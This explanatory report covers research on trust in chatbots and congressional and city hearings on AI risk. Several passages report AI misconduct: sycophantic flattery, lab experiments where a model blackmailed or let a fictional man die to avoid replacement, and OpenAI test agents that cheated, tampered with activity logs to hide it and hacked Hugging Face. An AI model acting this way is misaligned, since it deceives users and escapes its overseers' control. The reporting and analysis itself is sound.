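General awareness is of limited use to someone reading a particular answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026), published in November, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In the firm's late October results, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

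These percentages measure how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose a model can answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other ten. It will give 96 answers, of which about six are false. A user who trusts every answer will be right about 94% of the time but won't know which six are false, while a user who distrusts them all will reject 90 correct ones. To do better, users need some way to tell which answers are likely to be false.

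### How researchers measure calibrated trust

Trust in a chatbot is calibrated when it matches the chatbot's reliability. Researchers test this by showing people a chatbot's answers, asking how likely each answer is to be right, and comparing these estimates with how often the answers are right.

They sort the answers into groups by how confident people were, and work out how far confidence was from accuracy in each group. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

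calibration error = sum of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and share correct)

Suppose a woman reads 100 answers. She is 90% sure of 60 of them, but only 36 of those (60%) are correct. She is 50% sure of the other 40, and 20 of those (50%) are correct. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18, so her confidence is off by 18 percentage points on average.

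Someone can have a low calibration error without being able to tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. If 70% of the answers are right, someone who reports 70% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero but no idea which answers to believe. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination. They take every pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculate the share of pairs in which the person was more confident in the right one. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will score about 0.5, and someone who always can will score 1.

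*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 Americans. Each participant read a chatbot's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and others saw trivia. On the academic questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

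Participants also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination scores of only 0.59 to 0.60. A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer, which users normally never see. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than participants did, scoring between 0.75 and 0.78, but the models' explanations didn't convey which answers were doubtful.

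In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. People were rightly less confident in answers that began with words such as "I am not sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, even though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In cases where the wording matched the model's own probability, people's confidence was much more accurate. This suggests that a chatbot could help users judge when to trust it by saying how sure it is. Being told this didn't improve people's own answers to the questions, perhaps because most of them knew too little about the subject to find better ones.

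The study tested old models, including GPT-3.5, which was used in the first version of ChatGPT. The researchers also chose questions that the models answered with both high and low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People who trust a current model on ordinary questions will be right much more often. But as errors become rarer, users get less practice at noticing them.

### Whether people learn from a chatbot's mistakes

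People can talk to the same chatbot for months, which gives them time to find out how reliable it is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. In the first of four preregistered experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The instructions didn't mention this, but they did say that the adviser might not always be correct.

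In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. On the fifth question, the chatbot always disagreed with the student.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its fifth answer |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
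| Always wrong | 61% |

The students had clearly learned something, but 61% still followed a chatbot that had just been wrong four times in a row. Part of the reason is that they had been unsure about the fifth question. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, which makes the result less striking, though 61% is still well above that estimate.

People learned to tell reliable chatbots from unreliable ones only when the researchers revealed the correct answers. Across the experiments, people who got this feedback followed reliable chatbots 67% of the time and unreliable ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no advantage for the reliable chatbot. Trust was high from the start, rather than building up as the chatbot proved itself, and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

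Students could judge how often their chatbot had been wrong but not why. The researchers had instructed one chatbot to argue for the wrong answer every time, but students who talked to it thought it equally likely that its errors were accidental and that someone had told it to mislead them.

These were short conversations about puzzles, mostly with undergraduates, and nobody lost anything by being wrong. People might be more careful about a decision that affects their money or health. But they would also rarely learn the correct answer right away.

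### Health advice

Feedback on health advice is slow and often misleading. Most headaches go away, so a chatbot that told everyone their headache was harmless would seem reliable to nearly all its users, including some who should have seen a doctor sooner.

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a study of how chatbots advise patients, cites a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other health professional.

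In a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults in May, more than a quarter had used AI for medical information in the past week, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Just as many had acted on an AI answer without checking it. The two groups may be different people, and the unchecked answers may not have been medical, so the poll doesn't show that a quarter of Americans follow unchecked medical advice.

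In YouGov's spring survey, 22% of Americans thought AI was better than professionals at diagnosing medical conditions and 38% thought it was worse. But a person deciding whether to make an appointment is comparing the chatbot with a search engine, a relative or nothing at all. Consulting a chatbot can be sensible even if it is worse than a doctor, if it is free and available at any hour.

Accurate answers can also fail to help. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who writes only that they feel dizzy. The chatbot needs to ask for more details, but it gives a lot of relevant medical information first and puts its questions at the end, where a dizzy person could easily miss them. A national assessment published in 2006 found that 36% of American adults had basic health literacy or less. Users at that level may trust the chatbot to the right degree and still not understand what it is asking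 them to do.

### Flattery makes chatbots seem more trustworthy

Jones and colleagues also studied how the advisers in their experiments won people over, and found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Chatbots tend to flatter without being told to, which researchers call sycophancy.

The best-known study of the effects of sycophancy is Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to measure how this affects users.

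An earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues, from October 2025, describes two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version that treated their behaviour as reasonable or one that treated it as unreasonable. The table compares ratings of the agreeable and critical versions.

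| Rating after the conversation | Difference |
|---|---|
| How right the user had been in the conflict | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −10% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence and reliability | +8% |
| Trust in its honesty and good will | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% |

The users had no feedback on whether the advice was sound, and they trusted the chatbot more when it took their side. They were also no less likely to call the flattering chatbot objective or unbiased. This makes trust harder to calibrate, because agreement feels like evidence that an adviser is competent. Companies also have a reason to keep their chatbots agreeable, since users prefer them that way and come back more often.

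But the experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The critical version had instructions to treat the user's conduct as morally unacceptable, which is harsher than most friends would be. Some of the difference in trust could therefore come from people disliking unfair criticism rather than being won over by flattery. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may flatter more or less.

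### Influence without trust

Jones and colleagues provide some evidence that people who say they distrust AI can still be influenced by it. Students who had talked to the chatbot that was always wrong rated their willingness to rely on its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, although 61% of them had just adopted its fifth answer. They gave this rating after learning whether that answer was correct, so some may have trusted the chatbot until then.

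Chatbots also compare well with human persuaders. In another of the experiments, people followed advice from chatbots 83% of the time and advice from other participants 65% of the time. Those human advisers were amateurs, but *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was also more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

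Averages like these show that chatbots can be very persuasive in a society where distrust of AI is common, but they can't show whether people who distrust AI changed their minds as much as everyone else. One possible explanation for this persuasiveness is that readers who think a chatbot is unreliable can still find its reasoning convincing, especially if checking it would take an hour.

Many people fear that a chatbot could change their views without their noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up in conversation, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's position. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

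The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, so its users may have heard far fewer arguments. The experiment also covered only one policy, and people may react differently on a subject they know less about. Still, the result suggests that chatbots persuade mainly by presenting a case directly and at length. If so, a label telling users that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may not protect them much, because the chatbot in this experiment was most persuasive when it argued openly.

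### Do regular users worry less?

People who frequently use AI trust it more and are more hopeful about it than those who don't. The table shows results from NORC's November 2025 survey of a probability sample of 1,090 adults.

| Personal use of AI | At least some trust in its information | AI will make society better | AI will make society worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 80% | 66% | 31% |
| Weekly | 73% | 50% | 47% |
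| Occasional | 56% | 30% | 63% |
| Never | 20% | 19% | 65% |

Greater trust in AI's information doesn't always come with more hope about its effect on society. Occasional users were nearly three times as likely as people who never used AI to trust its information, but almost equally likely to expect it to make society worse.

When asked more detailed questions, heavy users express many of the usual worries about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a probability-based survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. Heavy users are people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and light users had used it less often.

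| Expect AI to have a negative effect on | Heavy users | Light users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country overall | 29% | 40% | 54% |
| Education and skills | 31% | 42% | 49% |
| Children's safety online | 55% | 63% | 66% |
| Jobs | 57% | 59% | 58% |
| Privacy and data security | 69% | 69% | 68% |

Heavy users were much less gloomy than non-users about the country and education, but just as gloomy about jobs and privacy. They were also almost as likely to say that the government had done too little to regulate AI (63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users).

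This may be because using a chatbot gives people evidence about some of these subjects and not others. Someone who has learned statistics from a chatbot has a reason to be hopeful about education. That experience is little evidence of what employers will do, and it might even make job losses seem more likely. Neither survey included questions about a loss of human control over AI or about the people who warn of it, so the results can't show whether frequent users take the warnings more or less seriously.

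Interviews from April 2026 show that people can appreciate AI and fear it at the same time. YouGov had an AI program interview more than 1,100 Americans about what they would say to the leaders of AI companies. About 63% talked about AI's use in everyday life, mostly favourably, and 20% brought up long-term dangers such as a loss of human control. The participants had agreed to chat with an AI interviewer, so they were probably more comfortable with AI than most people are.

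### Why use and worry are linked

NORC suggests that "familiarity with AI appears to build confidence", which would make warnings somewhat less persuasive as more people use chatbots. But users would also be less worried than non-users if using AI changed no one's opinion and worried people simply avoided it. For example, if 50 people in a group of 100 were worried about AI, and 20 of the worried and 40 of the unworried chose to use it, one in three users would be worried, compared with three in four non-users.

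Some people avoid AI because they distrust it. In the South Carolina survey, nearly half of those who had not used AI for work or study gave lack of trust as their main reason, up from about a quarter a year earlier. But worries about jobs, false information and democracy didn't predict who used AI once the researchers accounted for other factors, and they conclude that fear doesn't hold people back. One of those factors was how positive people felt about AI. Worry could affect that feeling, so controlling for it may have hidden part of worry's effect on use.

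Education and income could also produce the link. In NORC's survey, 78% of people with a bachelor's degree used AI in their personal lives, compared with 50% of those with a high school education or less. Graduates were also more likely to trust its information (61% to 41%). A graduate in a comfortable office job may have more uses for a chatbot and less to fear from it than a driver or a cashier.

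Trust in AI doesn't always rise as more people use it. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then declined, while the number of people who said they used AI kept growing. This is weak evidence against the idea that use creates trust, because bad news about AI could have reduced trust by more than personal experience raised it. The firm also found that trust in AI was rising outside the main English-speaking countries.

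Following the same people over time would be more informative. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 of its respondents in both the spring and summer of 2026, so researchers could check whether those who started using AI more became less worried than those who didn't. Its published results don't include that comparison. Even with that comparison, something else, such as a new job, could have changed both a person's AI use and their opinions.

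Researchers could learn more from an experiment that offered a random half of a group of non-users a free chatbot subscription and some training, then asked everyone about the AI warnings six months later. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome would depend on what people used the chatbot for. People who used it to write computer code would soon find out when it was wrong, because the program wouldn't run, but people who asked it for advice about their marriage might trust it just as much and never learn that the advice was wrong.

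## How testimony brings warnings before lawmakers

Members of Congress often hear warnings about AI from witnesses at public committee hearings. Since 2023, these discussions have shifted from what AI might do to what it has already done. But many lawmakers still respond to warnings about losing control of AI by talking about China.

### How a congressional hearing works

The chair of a committee or subcommittee, who belongs to the majority party, picks the subject of a hearing and most of the witnesses. The minority party usually picks at least one. *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the House Oversight Committee's page for a September hearing, lists three witnesses and labels one "Minority Witness". Committees can legally order people to testify by subpoena, but they mostly rely on invitations, which people can decline.

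Witnesses submit a written statement, which can run to many pages. At the hearing, the chair and the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) speak first. Each witness then usually has five minutes to speak, as at a joint House and Senate hearing on AI and the economy that Tech Policy Press transcribed. Some committees also put witnesses under oath, as a House cybersecurity subcommittee did at another hearing Tech Policy Press transcribed.

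Members then take turns asking questions, again usually for five minutes each, including the answers. A member who speaks for four minutes leaves one minute for the reply. If time runs out, the member can ask for a written answer "for the record".

The record is the permanent file of the hearing. It contains the transcript, the written statements and any later answers, and members can add other documents. Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, added a letter from Mark Zuckerberg to the record of a hearing on AI and competition, according to the committee's list of documents. Organisations without a witness can also submit their views, as the National Council on Disability did in its *Statement for the Record* (2026).

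A warning can get lost at any of these stages. A chair who wants to talk about AI in factories has no reason to invite someone who expects AI to cause human extinction. A witness with five minutes may give an alarming estimate and leave the reasons in the written statement, which few people read. Members may ask about something else, or ask so late that the answer arrives weeks afterwards. But a hearing can give a warning more force. A member can repeat it on camera and press a reluctant witness for a yes or no, and other lawmakers can quote the answer for years.

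### What senators and executives agreed on

The most detailed study of AI hearings is *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026). It covers six hearings on "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats had the majority and Richard Blumenthal was chair. Twenty-one people testified, for a total of 15 hours. Three hearings were about how to regulate AI, and the others were about journalism, faked election material and the views of industry insiders.

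Leach looked for passages, mostly about three lines long, that expressed a common belief about AI, and grouped them into themes. Unlike the researchers who analysed news coverage, she didn't count how often each theme appeared or report using a second coder. Her study can therefore show that people at the hearings expressed a belief and how they used it, but not how common it was. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared.

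- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Sam Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach argues that senators often dropped the industry's own qualifications in this way.
- **Nobody can stop AI.** William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image.
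- **American AI serves American values.** Rijul Gupta, who heads the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach. Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI and not for the technology itself.

Together, these beliefs made strict rules look wasteful, futile and un-American. The clearest case is the pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for in March 2023. Blumenthal told the second hearing, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI development to a gold rush. He may just have been predicting how his colleagues would vote. But as chair of the subcommittee, he had some influence over whether Congress would consider a pause. Leach objects that he treated it as impossible even though he knew experts supported it.

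Leach writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". She counts industry representatives as 10 of 16 participants, but her own list has 21 witnesses.

| Affiliation in Leach's list | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and research, or formerly in the industry | 5 |
| Universities, with no industry tie listed | 4 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
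| State government | 1 |

Only 8 of the 21 (38%) came purely from the technology industry. Adding the second group raises the share to 62%, but that group includes Yoshua Bengio, who signed the pause letter, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who testified at the hearing for insiders. It would be odd to count them as speaking for the industry. Leach's claim that senators neglected the harm AI was already doing is stronger, since no trade union or environmental group had a witness at any of the six hearings.

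### Testing the claim of industry influence

The second hearing, in July 2023, helps test whether companies influence senators mainly by supplying most of the witnesses, because industry did not dominate the panel. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Bengio and Russell had signed the pause letter four months earlier. If the makeup of the panel was what mattered most, a pause should have had its best chance at this hearing.

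The warnings did reach lawmakers. Amodei said that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks, and Russell wanted a way to shut down systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away", yet he dismissed a pause at the same hearing. Like Amodei, he accepted much of the danger without accepting a pause as the remedy.

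Russell also estimated that AI able to match people at most tasks would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, the largest claim about benefits that Leach quotes. He called this value "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Leach treats this as evidence that academics shared the industry's optimism. But the prospect of so much money is also a reason to expect companies to keep going when they shouldn't, so Russell's statement can serve as part of a warning.

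The order in which people spoke also counts against the idea that senators learned these beliefs from industry witnesses. Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third. Senator Chris Coons also raised his worry about Chinese values at the first hearing, before Dally or Gupta had appeared. Senators might have picked up these ideas from lobbyists or held them for years. Leach shows that senators and executives shared beliefs that made a pause look impossible, but not that senators got those beliefs from the executives' testimony.

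### Superintelligence at a hearing about China

In June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which deals with competition between the United States and China, held a hearing subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The official transcript is *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy.

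Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the committee that the country was in two races, one with China for economic and military power and another towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure that risk and recommended narrow talks with China if uncontrollable AI seemed close.

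Clark said that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. He also described the blackmail experiment that Andrew Ng thinks journalists misreported, in which Claude sometimes threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme and artificial, then shifted the warning from his own company's product to China, saying, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

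Fourteen members asked questions, and four asked about AI that deceives people or escapes their control. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the ranking member, showed a clip of what he called a "rogue AI army" and said it came from the film *The Matrix*. He then asked Clark about another Anthropic experiment, in which an AI let a fictional man die to avoid being replaced. Clark began to explain that the company tests its models in unusual situations. Krishnamoorthi cut in with "So the answer is yes", and Clark replied, "Correct." The exchange made the experiment's result clearer to viewers but left out most of the context.

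Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, asked whether he should worry that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data. Clark said he shouldn't, because AI companies do this kind of safety research and publish it. Dunn then asked about AI that behaves well for months and then changes. Clark said that such behaviour was very hard to detect, and that checking a single model would take one of Anthropic's teams about a month, to which Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

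Dunn had a point, since publishing evidence of a danger doesn't remove it. Mowshowitz makes the same objection in *Congress Asks Better Questions* and complains that Clark kept pulling back when members gave him chances to explain how serious the situation was. In Clark's defence, he had raised both the blackmail experiment and the short timeline himself. He also told Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that nobody would want an AI that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor. Even then, he ended by saying that the country would otherwise "lose the race".

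The five-minute limit cut off two discussions of superintelligence. Beall had just started to explain it, comparing people's future position to that of snails, when Seth Moulton ran out of time. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked first about jobs and government budgets, and then whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent superintelligence that the whole world would have to deal with. She had no time left for an answer, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing. The transcript has only a placeholder for their replies.

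Much of the rest of the hearing was about chips, energy and jobs. Even so, Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) Only four of the fourteen questioners raised the subject, so Wildeford's description suggests that lawmakers had discussed it very little in earlier hearings.

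### A hearing and a roundtable in spring 2026

On 3 March 2026, a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI titled "Less Hype, More Help". Its stated purpose was to examine how AI can improve lives, create jobs and drive economic growth (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd*, 2026). Three of the four witnesses came from companies: Rad AI, which works in radiology, the industrial software arm of Siemens, and the robot maker Agility Robotics. The fourth was Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution. His statement was about how to "maximize and sustain" the value of American AI (Muro, *Written statement*, 2026), so even the witness from outside industry had not come to warn about catastrophe.

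Neither the Senate Commerce panel's announcement of its AI hearing nor the opening statement by the chair, Ted Budd, mentions extinction or a loss of control. The choice of subject had already excluded those warnings, although the headline of Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) suggests that senators considered both descriptions of AI and chose one. The day before the hearing, the Center for AI and Digital Policy sent the committee written comments calling for formal safety standards, as Legis1 reports, but it had no witness at the hearing.

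Budd acknowledged that people worry about their jobs, their children and their communities, but his questions treated fear mainly as an obstacle to using AI. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Senator Budd Chairs Subcommittee Hearing to Evaluate Innovative Deployment of AI* (2026) quotes him asking Damion Shelton of Agility Robotics about the "general fear" of losing jobs to machines. Budd asked whether evidence of labour shortages in warehouses would help companies adopt robots there. Shelton, whose company sells robots, thought it would be very helpful.

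Someone who watched only this hearing would hardly have known that many AI researchers see some risk of catastrophe. It was still reasonable to hold a hearing on useful applications, and Congress would be poorly informed if it heard only about disasters.

Six weeks later, lawmakers raised the subject themselves. On 16 April, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing, on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with company executives, academics and policy experts. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes discussions of fake pornography, the use of AI in the war with Iran, and federal workers who give chatbots sensitive data. Many members also worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had restricted to selected customers because it was so good at hacking.

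Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology policy think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he also wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously. Beall, who had talked about superintelligence the year before, warned this time that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security concerns about AI.

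At this roundtable, the members sounded more alarmed than the experts they had invited. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" if Congress didn't deal with AI's effects. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible rules in time. Lawmakers don't always get their warnings from witnesses, and these members had evidently become worried beforehand, from the news or from voters at home.

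### Sanders's private briefing

The day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, news came out that Senator Bernie Sanders was inviting all his colleagues to a private briefing on AI. In his letter, Sanders cited Coxon's post and wrote of "the extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity", according to *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026). He scheduled the one-hour briefing for 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay appeared.

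The three speakers scheduled for Bernie Sanders's private Senate briefing on AI dangers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak (Stan, 2026). The guests at a closed-door Senate forum in September 2023 had included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Lawmakers disagreed then about what to do, because some were more worried about overregulation and others about the risks of AI (Fortune, 2023).

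Inviting only speakers who would stress the danger shapes the message as much as filling a panel with companies that sell AI. Sanders already had a bill to pause AI development, so he was looking for support rather than advice. Of the speakers, only Cotra could tell senators what had happened in a real incident as well as what might happen later.

A private briefing lets senators ask basic questions without embarrassment and gives them less reason to perform for cameras, but voters can't see what the speakers claimed or whether anyone challenged them. A search in early December 2026 found no published account of what people said in the room. Tegmark said afterwards that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He has campaigned for this for years and is not an independent judge of his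 own success. A week after the briefing, Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). He was already convinced of the danger, so the bill doesn't show that the speakers changed anyone's mind.

Sanders had organised a public discussion earlier in 2026 that included Chinese scientists, whose views are mostly missing from congressional debates about what China will do. One of them, Xue, called the idea of an AI race between the United States and China an "inaccurate narrative", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. Xue argued that both countries had an interest in AI safety research.

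### The "Rogue AI" hearing

On 30 September 2026, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The subcommittee's chair, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports what five witnesses said.

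| Witness | Affiliation | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter | METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI | Models are improving faster than the tools for monitoring them |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project, formerly OpenAI | Companies should slow the automation of AI research |
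| Paul Ohm | Georgetown University, law professor | Existing laws don't clearly cover harm by AI agents |
| Kurt Gaudette | Dragos, a security company | AI makes attacks on utilities faster and easier |

Painter gave the senators figures from a real event. OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to test their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with their activity logs. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

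These details gave members more to go on than they had at the June 2025 hearing, when they had only laboratory experiments and a film clip. Hobbhahn called recent incidents "warning shots" and said, "Next time, we may not be so lucky." Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how long it would be before AI communicated in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. He replied, "Minus 12 months," explaining that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language they couldn't fully understand. He said nobody yet had a reliable way to monitor such systems.

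Kokotajlo's prepared five-minute talk, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), gave several warnings about AI. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to reach superintelligence by having AI take over all of AI research, and he put the chance that they would do this by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He said people would then be like the board of a company whose staff were all AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on. He also argued that safety tests were becoming less informative because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

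His argument about tests drew on the Hugging Face incident. The agents had gone through some safety training and scored reasonably well on tests of whether they pursued the goals people intended, but they still attacked another company. The incident is stronger evidence than a forecast, though it doesn't show how often good scores are misleading.

Kokotajlo recommended letting outsiders see far more of what happens inside the companies. METR could investigate only one of several incidents and had just six days on OpenAI's premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also recommended cutting the share of computing power that the two companies spend on AI research and development from around half to, for example, 10%. Finally, he proposed judging whether company heads were sincere in calling for "pacing"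 by whether progress towards automated AI research visibly slowed down.

Hawley was more interested in who should pay for the damage. "If you break it, you pay for it", he said, and he asked why American law shouldn't apply this to AI companies. Ohm suggested holding companies strictly liable when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to vital infrastructure, which means they would pay even if nobody proved they were careless. Such a rule could make companies more careful, but it suits harms like a hacked website better than the disaster Kokotajlo described, which might leave no courts to award compensation. Hawley's focus on liability made the warning easier to legislate on but also narrower.

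Other senators brought up China again. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said that lawmakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place" if China didn't accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." This is close to the third belief that Leach found in 2023, but here another senator, Gallego, challenged it. He doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue AI agents operate freely in its economy. His argument shows that China has its own reasons to control AI, but China might still not slow down if the United States did, because a government can keep AI under tight control at home and still develop it quickly.

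### New York City's hearing

Five days later, Kokotajlo gave much the same warning to the New York City Council, at a hearing on a package of AI bills from the council's speaker, Julie Menin. It was the first hearing since 2022 in which all 51 members could take part. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, testified under subpoena, which the council rarely uses. Coxon testified voluntarily, according to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*.

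Coxon said that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this "could end in human extinction". He blamed a habit of building first and fixing problems later, which he thought acceptable for a photo-sharing app. He said that AI now writes most of the code at the companies developing it, and that people no longer check the code very carefully. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three".

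Turner also described trying to change Google from within. He had opposed a contract with the Pentagon that, he said, contained no restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying". He sent Demis Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures, and Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives. Turner said Google signed the contract before the executives had finished evaluating the proposals. Unlike his estimate of the chance of a takeover, this testimony described events he had taken part in, which other people could confirm or dispute.

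Council members heard confident warnings from people who had quit, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't tell them how big the risk was. A listener might find the companies' answer evasive, or more honest than a number nobody can check. The "one in three" estimate is one man's judgement, though it sounds precise, and it is far above the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey.

The council has much less power over frontier AI companies than Congress does, but its hearing brought the companies and their former employees before the same lawmakers. The Senate, by contrast, held its hearing on rogue agents without the head of the company whose agents had gone rogue.

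### Who gets to testify

After Coxon's resignation, several commentators complained that Congress was ignoring AI. Common Dreams quotes the journalist Eric Michael Garcia, who was aghast that there had been "almost zero hearings" about AI's threats to national security, privacy and employment. That is an exaggeration, since national security was the main subject of the June 2025 hearing. The House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape* shows that a House subcommittee also held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026. It would be fairer to complain that few hearings were mainly about losing control of AI.

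A search in early December 2026 found no count of witnesses by affiliation across all congressional hearings on AI. Leach's list covers only one series. The table adds five later hearings and groups trade associations and other industry bodies with companies.

| Hearing | Companies and industry bodies | Others |
|---|---|---|
| House, competition with China, June 2025 | 1 | 2 |
| House, the future of AI, September 2025 | 1 | 2 |
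| Senate, uses of AI, March 2026 | 3 | 1 |
| House, AI and cybersecurity, June 2026 | 3 | 1 |
| Senate, rogue AI, September 2026 | 1 | 4 |

Industry supplied 9 of these 19 witnesses, or 47%. Five hearings are too few to establish a trend, and they aren't a random sample, but industry's share varied widely. Industry had three of the four seats at the hearing on using AI and one of five at the hearing on AI out of control. Republicans controlled the Senate during both hearings, so party control alone can't explain the difference.

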